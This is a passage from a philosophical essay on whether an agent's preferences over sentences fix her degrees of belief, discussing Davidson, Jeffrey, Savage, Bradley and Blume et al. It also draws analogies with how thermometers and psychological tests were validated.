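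In Davidson's procedure, leeway in assigning beliefs also creates leeway in assigning meanings. Suppose the woman holds a sentence true when her degree of belief in it is at least 0.6. The first observer gives "I will not get a plot" a probability of 0.7 and counts it among the sentences she holds true. The second gives it 0.58 and leaves it out. Each observer then looks for meanings that make most of the sentences on their list true, but the lists differ. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that no threshold below 1 avoids this, because in Jeffrey's theory there is always some sentence just above the threshold on one account and just below it on another.

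The argument against interpretationism works equally well whether the agent's choices leave a little or a lot unsettled about its beliefs. For someone who wants to measure beliefs, the amount matters, because a small uncertainty still allows a useful measurement. A carpenter whose readings are uncertain by a tenth of an inch still knows a good deal about the length of a stud. How much the choices leave unsettled depends on the agent's range of desires and on what else the observer knows.

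### Four ways to remove the slack

#### Desires without limit

If there is no limit to how good things can get for an agent, no negative value of c will keep 1 + cU above 0 for every sentence, and if there is no limit to how bad they can get, no positive value will. An agent whose desires are unbounded in both directions therefore has only one set of degrees of belief that fits her ranking. It isn't quite enough that there is always something the agent prefers to any given thing, which is how Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the condition. For example, if the prizes are worth 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2, c could still be as low as −0.5.

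Few people seem to have desires like this, and they lead to trouble in the St Petersburg paradox. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays a prize worth 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to its average value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. An agent whose desires are unbounded would have to prefer playing this game to receiving any definite prize, including every prize the game could pay. Joyce takes this to show that unbounded desires are irrational. Even if they are not, it is hard to believe that a person with moderate desires has no definite beliefs.

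#### Savage's acts

Savage's theory does give a unique set of probabilities. An observer can find out whether an agent thinks rain or frost more likely by offering her a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if there is frost. Her choice shows which she thinks more likely, provided that the prize is worth the same to her in either weather. To make such comparisons possible for every event, Savage assumed that the agent has preferences among all ways of assigning consequences to states of the world. These include "constant acts", which have the same consequence whatever happens.

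Bradley uses life insurance to illustrate the difficulty. A payment is not worth the same to the agent when she is dead as when she is alive, so the observer has to describe the consequence more fully, as "paid, and dead". But then the theory requires an act with this consequence in states where she is alive. The mathematician Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts need not be available, and that they serve "something like construction lines in geometry". Bradley thinks he underestimated the problem. A geometer can draw a construction line, but it is hard to see how anyone could have a reasonable preference about being dead in a world where she is alive.

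Without the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state, the agent's choices again fail to settle her probabilities, and the problem is worse than before. Suppose that "£100 if it rains" adds 30 to the value of an option. The agent may think the chance of rain is 0.3 and value £100 at 100 when it rains, or she may think the chance is 0.6 and value the money at 50. Bradley shows that the choice of probabilities is then arbitrary, because the values can always change to compensate. The philosophers Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu proved in 2018 that a version of Savage's theory needs only two constant acts, which are acts with the same consequence in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even one such act would need to have the same consequence whether or not a meteorite wipes out humanity.

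Savage's method also assumes some knowledge of the agent's beliefs. He compares two acts by looking only at the states in which their consequences differ, and Bradley points out that this is reasonable only if the acts do not affect how likely the states are. The observer therefore has to know whether the agent thinks the acts affect those likelihoods, which is part of what the method should reveal. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that the observer draws up the list of states and consequences, and the agent may divide up the possibilities differently.

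#### A separate ranking of beliefs

Joyce suggests adding a second ranking, which orders sentences by how confident the agent is of them. If this ranking meets the right conditions, the two rankings together fix a single set of probabilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter can't work out the second ranking from preferences, since it is meant to supply what preferences leave out. Joyce does not think that beliefs reduce to preferences.

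The observer doesn't need the whole second ranking, though. When only c is unknown, one well-chosen comparison is enough to find it. If the observer has the first observer's numbers and learns that the woman thinks getting a plot is exactly as likely as staying on the waiting list, then c must be 0.125. Those two outcomes then have a probability of 0.375 each, and the third has 0.25. Everything else she believes follows from the same value of c.

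Davidson gave up using which sentences an agent holds true as evidence, but this evidence could support a rougher comparison of this kind before the observer understands any of the sentences. Suppose the woman accepts the sentence that means "I will not get a plot" but doesn't accept the one that means "I will not stay on the waiting list". The first observer gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.58 and 0.64. If she accepts a sentence only when its probability meets a standard that is the same for both, the second observer must be wrong. But people may not apply the same standard to every sentence. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that people hesitate to accept "my lottery ticket will lose", but readily accept that they won't be buying holiday property in the Bahamas next year. Comparisons between sentences about similar matters are therefore safer.

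#### Conditionals

Bradley's own remedy is to include sentences with "if" in the ranking. A person might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Once the ranking includes enough sentences like these, it fits only one set of probabilities. Under some further assumptions, "if it rains, I get A, and if it does not, I get B" has the same value as one of Ramsey's gambles, which is one way to see why only one set fits.

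Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice could reveal a preference between conditionals. An observer can offer chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but the choice shows only which dinner the person prefers, not which conditional. This is a problem for an observer who makes sentences true, but much less so for one who presents them as possible news. Their other objection is harder to answer. The "if" in Bradley's theory isn't truth-functional, so Davidson's observer can't use the Sheffer stroke to identify it. Treating it as truth-functional would let the observer identify it, but the choices would then again fail to fully settle the agent's beliefs, which is the problem the "if" was supposed to solve.

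An observer who already understands the agent's language can also choose between accounts in another way. Suppose the woman learns she has a contract that pays a prize if a coin lands heads. Winning is worth 2 to her, losing is worth −2, and the first observer thinks she gives heads a probability of 0.5. The second observer, with c still at 0.2, must say she gives heads a probability of 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7 once the contract exists. If the contract pays on tails instead, the second observer must say she gives tails a probability of 0.7. On the second account, then, she thinks coins tend to land on whichever side pays her.

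The principle of charity favours the first account, since few people believe that coins tend to land the way they want. Rabinowicz doubts that charity can help so early, but he allows in a note that difficulties in assigning meanings might lead the observer to revise earlier steps. But a woman who really was a wishful thinker about coins would have exactly the same ranking, and a charitable observer would fail to notice her wishful thinking. In the 1954 experiment, prizes did influence some students' beliefs about the dice.

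### Not enough sentences

The theorem that leaves only c open doesn't strictly apply to sentences. Bolker and Jeffrey assume that the propositions an agent ranks meet two conditions, and Rabinowicz includes a proof by the philosopher Sten Lindström that the sentences of a language can't meet both.

The first condition is that the propositions are "atomless", meaning that for every consistent proposition there is a stronger consistent one, so the observer can always divide a possibility further. The second is that they are "complete", meaning that for any collection of propositions, even an infinite one, there is a single proposition exactly as strong as all of them together.

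A language can meet the first condition if it has infinitely many basic sentences, meaning sentences that don't contain "not", "and" or "or". Each sentence uses only finitely many of these, so we can always strengthen it by adding "and" and a basic sentence it doesn't contain. But such a language can't also meet the second condition. If it did, we could choose either the sentence or its negation for every basic sentence, and some single sentence would be exactly as strong as this whole infinite collection. That sentence would settle the truth of every basic sentence, so no consistent sentence could be stronger, which contradicts the first condition. If the language has only finitely many basic sentences, the second condition holds but the first fails, because joining all of them or their negations with "and" gives a sentence that we can't strengthen without contradiction.

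The difficulty is that all the sentences of a language can be listed as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends, and no collection of propositions that can be listed this way meets both conditions. Jeffrey used the conditions to prove that there are probabilities and desirabilities that fit the agent's preferences. Without the conditions, an agent's preferences could meet all his other requirements and still not fit any.

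Rabinowicz concludes that Davidson's project is "doomed from the start" if it depends on the full theorem, but he considers whether an approximate result might be enough. Davidson never claimed that interpretation could remove all indeterminacy, and no ruler measures length to infinitely many decimal places. An approximate result would require proving that the theorem holds approximately for a language with enough sentences, which Rabinowicz says would not be easy. The proof would need to show that any finite ranking that passes certain tests fits some set of probabilities and desirabilities, at least closely. It would also need to limit how much the sets that fit can differ, apart from the differences due to c, and show that this limit shrinks as the language grows.

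Even a ranking that looks orderly may not fit any probabilities, as the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern show with a small example. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, describe preferences like those of a man who likes a cake better than a book and a book better than a pen. He also has these three preferences:

a cake if it rains and a book if it is dry, over a book if it rains and a cake if it is dry

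a book if it rains and a pen if it is dry, over a pen if it rains and a book if it is dry

a pen if it rains and a cake if it is dry, over a cake if it rains and a pen if it is dry

In the first two cases he wants the better prize to depend on rain, as if he thought rain more likely than not. In the third he wants it to depend on dry weather. His preferences are transitive, and his choice between two options never depends on a result they share, so he passes two of the usual tests. But whether it rains or stays dry, the three options he prefers give one cake, one book and one pen between them, and so do the three he rejects. The two groups must therefore have the same total value, although he prefers each option in the first group to its partner in the second.

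Blume and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called cancellation. If two groups of options give the same prizes in every state, the agent can't prefer each option in the first group to its partner in the second. They prove that a finite set of preferences fits some probabilities and values exactly when it meets this condition. For any finite set of options, an observer has to check only finitely many cases. This is the kind of existence result Rabinowicz asks for, but it applies to gambles, not to Jeffrey's sentences.

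### Preferences over programs

Blume and colleagues were responding to Savage's theory rather than trying to repair Davidson's. Savage's theory assumes that a decision comes with a list of states and a list of consequences, but they thought that people rarely face decisions in that form. People think in sentences such as "if the broker recommends it, buy the shares, otherwise do nothing". Blume and colleagues therefore start from preferences over simple programs of the form "if t then a else b", where t is a sentence that may be true or false, and a and b are either basic actions or further programs. The theorem then supplies the states, outcomes, probabilities and values.

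This lets Blume and colleagues describe agents who respond to wording. In an experiment by McNeil and colleagues (1982), people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that 90 out of 100 patients live through the period after surgery, and others read that 10 out of 100 die during it, with matching figures for later years and for radiation. In the first group 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent in the second. Jeffrey's theory requires an agent to treat the two descriptions alike. In the theory of Blume and colleagues, "90 live" and "10 die" are separate sentences, equivalent only if the agent connects them. An agent who does not connect them can still have probabilities and values that fit all his choices.

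The theorem does not say which probabilities are the right ones. Suppose an agent ranks four programs in this order:

1. have cake
2. if it rains then have cake, else have a biscuit
3. if it rains then have a biscuit, else have cake
4. have a biscuit

If the agent values cake the same in all weathers, and likewise biscuits, the observer can conclude that the agent thinks rain more likely than not. Any probability above 0.5, whether 0.51 or 0.99, fits the choices equally well, and so do any two values that put cake above biscuits. Four programs are too few to narrow these down further.

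Even the conclusion that the agent thinks rain is more likely than not depends on how the observer describes the outcomes. If the agent enjoys cake more when it is raining, "cake in the rain" and "cake in dry weather" are different outcomes. Suppose the agent values cake over a biscuit by 10 in the rain and by only 1 when it is dry, and thinks the chance of rain is 0.3. Having cake depend on rain is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and having it depend on dry weather is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the ranking is the same as before even though the agent thinks rain is less likely than dry weather. Blume and colleagues write that talk of beliefs and desires makes sense for these decisions only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

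In a richer version of the language, programs can include randomization with known chances, for example "do a with a chance of 0.4, otherwise do b". If the agent can compare any two programs, its preferences determine the programs' expected values, except for the choice of unit and zero. If the agent can't compare some programs, describing it may require a set of probabilities or values. It then counts as preferring one program to another only if that preference holds under every member of the set. This seems more realistic than assuming that people have a settled preference between any two long programs.

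An observer who shares a language with the agent could use programs to run Ramsey's kind of test on descriptions in the agent's own words, without deciding beforehand which descriptions the agent treats as equivalent. Davidson's observer couldn't begin with programs, because someone who doesn't know the agent's language can't recognize its "if … then … else".

### Fitting the choices and having the beliefs

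Even if exactly one set of probabilities and desirabilities fitted an agent's choices, it would be a further claim that those probabilities were the agent's beliefs. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), the philosophers Meacham and Weisberg discuss how others have used representation theorems to say what degrees of belief are and to justify rules of rationality, such as the rule that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Meacham and Weisberg object that a theorem proves only that an agent can be represented as having certain degrees of belief, which does not by itself show that she has them.

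Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that a theorem's probabilities are unique only if the observer also assumes that agents maximize expected value. In a simple version of his argument, suppose the woman's "confidence levels" are the squares of the first observer's probabilities for the plot, so that 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 become 0.09, 0.16 and 0.09. If she weights each outcome by the square root of her confidence level, she will make exactly the same choices as before. But her confidence levels add up to 0.34 rather than 1, which breaks the laws of probability, so we can't infer from her choices that her beliefs obey those laws.

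However, squaring the numbers seems only to change the notation, because it keeps the order of the woman's beliefs and anyone can recover the original numbers by taking square roots. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales fits squaring much better than it fits a change in c, which can reverse the order. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott takes up Zynda's example and tries to work out when two representations describe the same state of mind and when they describe different ones.

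Interpretationists reply more generally that having a belief is nothing more than fitting the best account of this kind. Lewis thought that everyday psychology defines belief and desire by how they arise, combine with each other and lead to action. He described decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". If he was right, asking whether an agent who fits the theory really has the beliefs makes no more sense than asking whether something that does everything a corkscrew does is really a corkscrew.

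This answers Meacham and Weisberg's objection only if one account fits best. If two accounts fit equally well and disagree about what the woman thinks more likely, an interpretationist has to accept that there is no fact about which she thinks more likely, or find another reason to prefer one account. Lewis preferred some interpretations of words to others because some properties are more natural and so are better candidates for what a word means. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson see no sense in which one of the woman's two sets of probabilities is more natural than the other. They also mention J. Robert G. Williams's stranger alternative, in which an agent has almost no confidence in anything outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it. Williams argues that her choices can't rule this out.

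Ordinary people don't fit the theory exactly, either. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a value of 0, the first choice means that 0.11 times the value of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the value of $5 million, and the second means that it is less. Bradley reports that many experiments have confirmed the pattern, and that many subjects keep to their choices after someone points out the conflict.

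People like this plainly have beliefs, so an interpretationist can't require a perfect fit. Requiring only the best available fit seems reasonable, but the interpretationist then has to say how to measure fit, and different measures may favour different accounts. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed for such choices, describes them better by replacing probabilities with "decision weights". But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that this leaves open which degrees of belief lie behind the weights.

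Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) object to defining beliefs by preferences at all. They imagine a monk who has become indifferent to everything. He still thinks that rain is likely, but he has no preference about which sentences are true. Every sentence ties with a tautology in his ranking, so every set of probabilities fits it. Someone who identifies beliefs with whatever explains preferences has to say either that the monk has no definite beliefs or that his beliefs consist in what he would choose if he began to care about something. The second answer is hard to test, since whatever made him care might also change his beliefs.

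The monk is a much bigger problem for a definition of belief than for a method of measuring it. A thermometer that works only between −40 and 50 degrees can still measure the temperature of a room, though it would be a poor way to define temperature. To find out what the monk believes, an observer would need other evidence, such as what he says when asked about the weather and whether he looks surprised when it stays dry.

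## Telling a right way of recording preferences from a wrong one

Every calculation so far assumes that the observer has recorded which sentences the agent would rather have true. If the agent was instead choosing the likelier sentence, the more familiar one or whichever card was on the right, careful arithmetic will not correct the error.

Davidson thought that a mistake like this would be evident from the results. In *What Thought Requires* he says that if an observer first tries the wrong operation, "the theory will yield nothing intelligible". His reason is that thought and meaning have such a rich structure that only a workable way of recording preferences will fit it. He adds that people take the same attitude to physical measurement and to understanding one another in ordinary life. If he is right, an observer can try one operation after another and keep the one whose results make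 sense.

### The comparison with length

Davidson's example from physics is the law that "longer than" is transitive. The law applies to sticks only once someone specifies how to compare two of them, and it then covers every pair, including those that nobody will ever compare. A single circle, in which one stick is longer than a second, the second is longer than a third, and the third is longer than the first, would then refute the whole theory, because no assignment of numbers to the sticks can represent it.

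A careless carpenter could easily find such a circle among rods of nearly the same length. At noon the brass rod is longer than the iron one, and the iron rod is longer than the wooden one. At dawn, when the cold has shrunk the metal, the wooden rod is longer than the brass one. The carpenter would conclude that he should have compared all the rods at the same temperature, not that rods have no length. Davidson expects an observer of preferences to respond the same way when a ranking makes no sense.

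But length is also an awkward case for Davidson. If the carpenter puts the sticks on a balance and records the heavier one as "longer", he will find no circles in his rankings, and two sticks joined end to end will have the sum of their separate values. His record passes the usual tests for length even though he has measured weight. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to warn against relying on correlations. With stacks of identical cubes, the readings of a balance rise in step with those of a ruler, though the two instruments measure different things. The theory of length requires so little that many other quantities satisfy it. Davidson's claim about preferences therefore depends on how much more Jeffrey's theory requires.

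### How few rankings pass

It requires a good deal. By the desirability axiom, "s or t" has to rank between s and t when the two are incompatible. Take the woman who has applied for a vegetable plot and is certain that exactly one of X, Y and Z will happen. With "or" she can also form "X or Y", "X or Z", "Y or Z" and "X or Y or Z", and the last of these serves as her tautology. Ignoring ties, there are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 ways to rank the seven sentences. The axiom sets six conditions:

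- "X or Y" is between X and Y
- "X or Z" is between X and Z
- "Y or Z" is between Y and Z
- the tautology is between X and "Y or Z"
- the tautology is between Y and "X or Z"
- the tautology is between Z and "X or Y"

Suppose the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z. Five of the sentences must then come in the order X, "X or Y", Y, "Y or Z", Z. The tautology must rank below "X or Y" and above "Y or Z", so it goes just above or just below Y.

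If the tautology is above Y, then "X or Z" must be above the tautology, because the tautology is between Y and "X or Z". "X or Z" must also be below X, but it can be above or below "X or Y", so there are two possible rankings. If the tautology is below Y, the same reasoning puts "X or Z" below the tautology and above Z. It can then be above or below "Y or Z", which gives two more rankings. This order of X, Y and Z therefore allows four rankings. With six such orders, 24 of the 5,040 rankings are possible, or one in 210.

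An operation that recorded only noise would therefore have less than a 0.5% chance of passing. With four outcomes instead of three, there are 15 sentences and more than a trillion rankings, and a ranking must meet many more conditions to pass.

Wrong operations are seldom random, though. Imagine that the agent has no idea what the observer wants and puts the cards in alphabetical order, and that the card with the tautology reads "X or Z or Y". The cards then run:

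X; X or Y; X or Z; X or Z or Y; Y; Y or Z; Z

This ranking meets all six conditions and is the same one the woman gave when thinking about her plot. A card reading "X or Y or Z" would have come one place higher and broken one condition. Rewording a card reveals the mistake immediately, because "Z or X" goes to the bottom of the pile when it should tie with "X or Z". Meeting the conditions is therefore good evidence that the preferences were recorded correctly only if the observer has tested many sentences in several wordings.

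### Recording likelihood by mistake

Davidson's claim holds up well against the traveller who points to the sentence he believes. Say that a woman thinks s is 70 per cent likely, and that the observer, without realizing it, records how likely she finds each sentence and treats the result as its desirability. A tautology has a likelihood of 1, so the observer takes 1 off every value to put the tautology at 0. That leaves s at −0.3 and not-s at −0.7. The probability formula then gives

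prob(s) = 0.7 ÷ (−0.3 + 0.7) = 1.75

prob(not-s) = 0.3 ÷ (−0.7 + 0.3) = −0.75

The two results add up to 1, as the algebra guarantees, but neither of them can be a probability.

An observer who starts without knowing the woman's word for "not" would fail earlier, at the second step of the procedure. Her tautologies rank above both s and not-s, so the connective that really does mean "not both" would fail the test for the Sheffer stroke, and the observer would reject it. No other truth-functional connective would pass either, provided that her degrees of belief are reasonably varied and the observer keeps Davidson's requirement that s | s and t | t not always tie. In the vegetable plot example, a ranking by likelihood breaks all six conditions, because every "or" sentence is likelier than either of its parts.

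Once the observer realizes that the record is a ranking by confidence, he can use it as the separate ranking that Joyce wanted to add to the ranking by preference.

A slight leaning towards likely sentences is harder to catch. Suppose the woman chooses mainly by preference but marks each sentence down by 0.3 times the chance that it is false. Getting a parcel is worth 2 to her and has a probability of 1/3, so its reading is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Getting no parcel is worth −1, so its reading is −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. The observer calculates a degree of belief of 1.1 ÷ 2.9, or 0.38, instead of the correct 0.33, and is unlikely to notice the error because 0.38 is also a plausible value.

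The error does show up in other sentences. A letter from Anna and a letter from Ben are each worth 4 to her and have a probability of 0.2, so each gets a reading of 4 − 0.24 = 3.76. "Anna or Ben" gets 4 − 0.18 = 3.82, when it should tie with both. The error shows only when two sentences are nearly equal in value, which is also when Davidson and Marschak's students most often reversed their choices. But ordinary wavering would put "Anna or Ben" too low about as often as too high, while a leaning towards likely sentences always puts it too high, so an observer could tell the difference with enough near-ties.

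### Wrong records that make perfect sense

Many wrong operations still give an intelligible result, but Davidson does not discuss them. The desirability axiom requires the agent to average but does not restrict what the agent averages.

A farmer might misunderstand the observer and rank sentences by how much rain he would expect if they were true. He expects 10 millimetres tomorrow if the wind is from the west and none otherwise, and he thinks a west wind is 40 per cent likely. On average he expects 4 millimetres, so a west wind stands 6 above the neutral point and any other wind 4 below it. The formula gives a west wind a probability of 4 ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.4, which matches his belief. His ranking also passes every other test. The observer therefore measures his beliefs correctly but wrongly concludes that he wants rain, when he has just cut his hay and wants it to stay dry.

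So this kind of mistake makes the measured desires wrong but doesn't affect the measured beliefs. An observer who shares the agent's language and cares only about beliefs could deliberately ask which of two sentences would lead the agent to expect more rain. Even Eriksson and Hájek's monk, who is indifferent to everything, could answer. The observer could then measure the monk's degree of belief in anything the monk thinks is relevant to the weather, though for other sentences the formula would still give 0 ÷ 0.

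Recording every preference backwards has the same effect in an extreme form. This could happen if the agent hands over the card she least wants and the observer takes it for her choice. A sentence that ranks between two others still does when the order is reversed, so the reversed ranking passes whenever the true one would. For the woman and her parcel, values of 2 and −1 become −2 and 1, and the formula still gives −1 ÷ (−2 − 1) = 1/3. The observer also identifies the same word for "not", because the test for the Sheffer stroke gives the same result in either direction. Davidson's observer works out meanings from degrees of belief, so those are right too. The observer would conclude that the agent has ordinary beliefs about the world but wants to be cold, ill and friendless.

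Nobody would accept that description of a person, but we reject it because of an assumption about what people want. Rabinowicz quotes a 1985 passage in which Davidson extends the principle of charity to such assumptions. The interpreter should attribute to agents needs and values that he shares, or can imagine sharing if he had their history. This lets the interpreter detect a complete reversal, but it doesn't help with the farmer, because plenty of farmers do long for rain.

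The measured beliefs can also be wrong when the agent answers as someone else, like a lawyer speaking for a client or a language model playing a character. If the lawyer does this consistently, the observer gets an orderly set of beliefs and desires, but they are the ones the lawyer imagines the client has. The agent may also mix two people's attitudes. Suppose a secretary answers for her employer, who hopes a meeting is cancelled. He values cancellation at 10 and the meeting going ahead at 0, and he thinks the two are equally likely. The secretary has read the latest emails and thinks cancellation is 90 per cent likely. If she averages his values using her own probabilities, she gets 9, so cancellation is 1 above neutral and the meeting going ahead is 9 below. The observer then calculates a degree of belief in cancellation of 0.9. The answers are perfectly consistent, but they combine the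 employer's desires with the secretary's beliefs and so describe neither person.

Research on eyewitnesses shows that a measure can give clear but misleading results for a long time. According to Pedersen and colleagues, many studies compared police line-ups using measures of "probative value", and concluded that showing witnesses the people in a line-up one at a time works better than showing them side by side. The finding influenced guidelines from the US Department of Justice, and by 2013 a third of American police precincts used the one-at-a-time method. Later researchers found faults in the measures. When they used measures based on a theory that separates witnesses' response bias from their ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones, the supposed advantage disappeared.

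### When the results make no sense

An unintelligible result does not prove that the operation was wrong, either. The agent may be reasoning badly, or the theory may be wrong about how people value things. In *Could There Be a Science of Rationality?*, Davidson admits that his formal theory assumes perfect logic, leaves no room for irrationality and is "powerless to explain it". He says interpreters have to add large doses of charity to apply it to real people. But what counts as intelligible then depends on how much error they allow for. Almost everyone would seem unintelligible if interpreters allowed for no error, while unlimited allowance would make it impossible to rule out any operation.

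Some of the students who failed the checks in the 1954 experiment were very tense, which may explain their erratic choices. But the tension might equally be a fault of the procedure, since the same students could have chosen consistently in a calmer setting.

Physicists have the same difficulty. The French physicist Pierre Duhem held that an experiment can condemn "only a whole theoretical group" and never a single hypothesis, as quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on a book by Hasok Chang. Psychologists met the problem when they designed tests for traits such as anxiety, because they had no agreed standard to check the tests against. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) lists three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the trait, the theory of the trait is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. For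 example, a theory of paranoia predicted that certain signs in people's answers to the Rorschach ink-blot test would be common among paranoid patients. If they are not, the link between the signs and the theory is unreliable, but the result alone does not show whether the signs or the theory is at fault. Cronbach and Meehl call the investigator's choice of what to work on next a gamble.

An observer can better judge whether the operation, the agent or the theory is at fault by trying several operations on several agents. If everyone's rankings are disorderly under one operation and orderly under another, the first operation is probably at fault. If one agent's rankings are disorderly under every operation while other people's are orderly, that agent is probably at fault. The theory is suspect when most people depart from it in the same direction, however the observer asks, and stand by their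 answers after someone explains the conflict. Many people do this in Allais's problem. Several faults can occur together, so these patterns support a diagnosis but don't prove it.

Cronbach and Meehl also insist that anyone who changes a test, or even the way of scoring it, has to validate it again on fresh data. This matters for Davidson's suggestion that the observer should drop an operation that fails and try another, because if an observer tried a hundred meaningless operations on the seven sentences about the plot, there would be about a 38 per cent chance that at least one would pass. An operation chosen in this way should have to pass again with three outcomes that played no part in the choice, which a meaningless operation would do one time in 210.

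### Checking a measure without a standard

We cannot check an operation for recording preferences by comparing its results with what the agent really prefers, because the operation is supposed to be how we find that out. *The experimental psychology behind coordination* (Padovani, 2026) describes the problem of linking a theoretical term such as "temperature" to something observable, and treats psychologists' problem of validating a test as closely analogous. The early history of the thermometer is useful here because the people who built the first thermometers had no trustworthy instrument to check them against.

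*How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains a circular problem that Chang describes. One needs a thermometer to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, but one needs to know which liquid expands evenly to choose a thermometer. The choice of liquid affects the reading. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26, according to NYU's notes.

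In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tested thermometers in cases where he could work out the right answer beforehand. He reasoned that a mixture of equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should be halfway between them, which was 40 on his 80-degree scale. At that point a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. An observer of preferences can run a similar test with a fair die, by checking whether the agent's degree of belief in each face comes out at one sixth. De Luc's test assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, which the chemist John Dalton denied. The observer's test assumes that the agent thinks the die is fair, but the pilot studies for the 1954 experiment showed that most people had a favourite side even with an ordinary coin.

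Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimenter of the 1840s, tested whether thermometers of the same kind agreed when he varied something that shouldn't matter. He did not try to prove that any of them was correct. At about 350 degrees, one mercury thermometer read 354 and another, made with a different glass, read 360.5. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340, so Regnault chose air thermometers.

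An observer can apply the same test to preferences by varying the position of the cards, the wording and the person who asks, and seeing how far the ranking moves. But the NYU notes point out that two kinds of thermometer could each have passed Regnault's test and still disagreed with each other. A farmer who ranks sentences by expected rainfall would also give the same ranking every time. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can lower a test's validity. Consistency counts in favour of a test only when the theory of the trait predicts it.

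### Agreement between different operations

One operation can be consistently wrong, so it helps to compare several that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. The physicist Claude Pouillet did this to find the temperature at which mercury freezes, which a mercury thermometer can't measure. Granados Mateo reports that Pouillet used an air thermometer, a thermocouple (which responds to temperature electrically) and several alcohol thermometers. He could not fully trust any of them at such low temperatures, but they all gave readings of around −40 degrees, and instruments that relied on gas, metal and alcohol were unlikely to share the same error.

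With preferences, the observer first has to work out when two ways of recording them should agree. Announcing news and offering to make sentences true should give different results for the farmer's barometer but the same result for his cake, so sentences like the one about the cake are a fairer test. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that choices and prices gave different results even for simple bets.

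Different ways of recording preferences can agree and still all be wrong if they share a weakness. A secretary who answers according to her employer's preferences instead of her own will probably do so whether the observer asks her a question, announces news or offers her a choice. Her behaviour when she thinks nobody is studying her is better evidence. If the record shows that she hopes the meeting is off, but she spends the morning trying to make sure it goes ahead, then the record describes somebody else's hopes. Such behaviour would also expose a record with the preferences reversed, such as one that lists a farmer as wanting rain when he is covering his hay to keep it dry.

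When observer and agent share a language, the observer can also change the instructions. Cronbach and Meehl describe experimenters who gave people the same test twice, telling them once to answer truthfully and once to make themselves look good to an employer. A large difference between the scores limits how much any single score reveals about what the person is usually like. The secretary could rank the sentences once for herself and once for her employer. If the two rankings are identical although their interests differ, she probably did not follow one of the instructions.

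### Predicting new choices

Another check is to calculate the agent's degrees of belief and desirabilities from some of her choices and use them to predict others. For the vegetable plot, the first observer had probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for X, Y and Z, and values of 2, −0.5 and −4/3, which made "X or Y" worth 0.57. He can now bring in a coin that the woman thinks fair and doesn't care about, and work out the value of a sentence she has not yet ranked:

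X, or else Z and the coin lands heads: (0.3 × 2 + 0.15 × (−4/3)) ÷ 0.45 = 0.89

He predicts that she will prefer this sentence to "X or Y". This is a good test because a cruder rule, based only on her liking Y better than Z, predicts the opposite. If the observer makes twenty such predictions and all are right, guesswork is not a serious explanation, since twenty guesses between two cards would all be right less than once in a million attempts.

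Successful predictions would not settle whether she thinks the plot or the waiting list more likely, because the second observer disagrees about that and makes exactly the same predictions. They also wouldn't show that the numbers measure anything. Pedersen and colleagues imagine a survey that asks how many Beach Boys records people have bought. The answers would correlate with age, and so would help to predict arthritis and heart disease, but nobody would say that the survey measured a quantity called Beach Boys health.

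Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to predictions about very different things, because each one connects the test with a different part of the theory. They describe a scale in a personality questionnaire that psychologists developed from patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Hunters in Minnesota who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors also scored high, as clinicians familiar with the scale would have predicted. It would be hard to explain both results by a similarity between the questions and the behaviour. For a ranking of sentences, the equivalent would be to predict which newspaper the woman buys, how long she waits for a late bus and whether she takes an umbrella.

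### New evidence and what causes the choices

Beliefs should change when evidence does, and an observer can often calculate beforehand by how much. For the farmer, a dry day was worth 5 and a wet one −5, and a high barometer reading would raise the probability of a dry day from 0.5 to 0.9. The observer can work out the 0.9 from the farmer's first ranking by dividing his degree of belief in "the barometer reads high and tomorrow is dry" by his degree of belief in "the barometer reads high". Now let him look at the barometer and see that it does read high. His situation as a whole is worth 4 on the old scale, and this becomes the new neutral point. A dry day is therefore only 1 above neutral, because he already expects it, and a wet day is 9 below. From a second ranking the observer should get

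prob(dry) = 9 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.9

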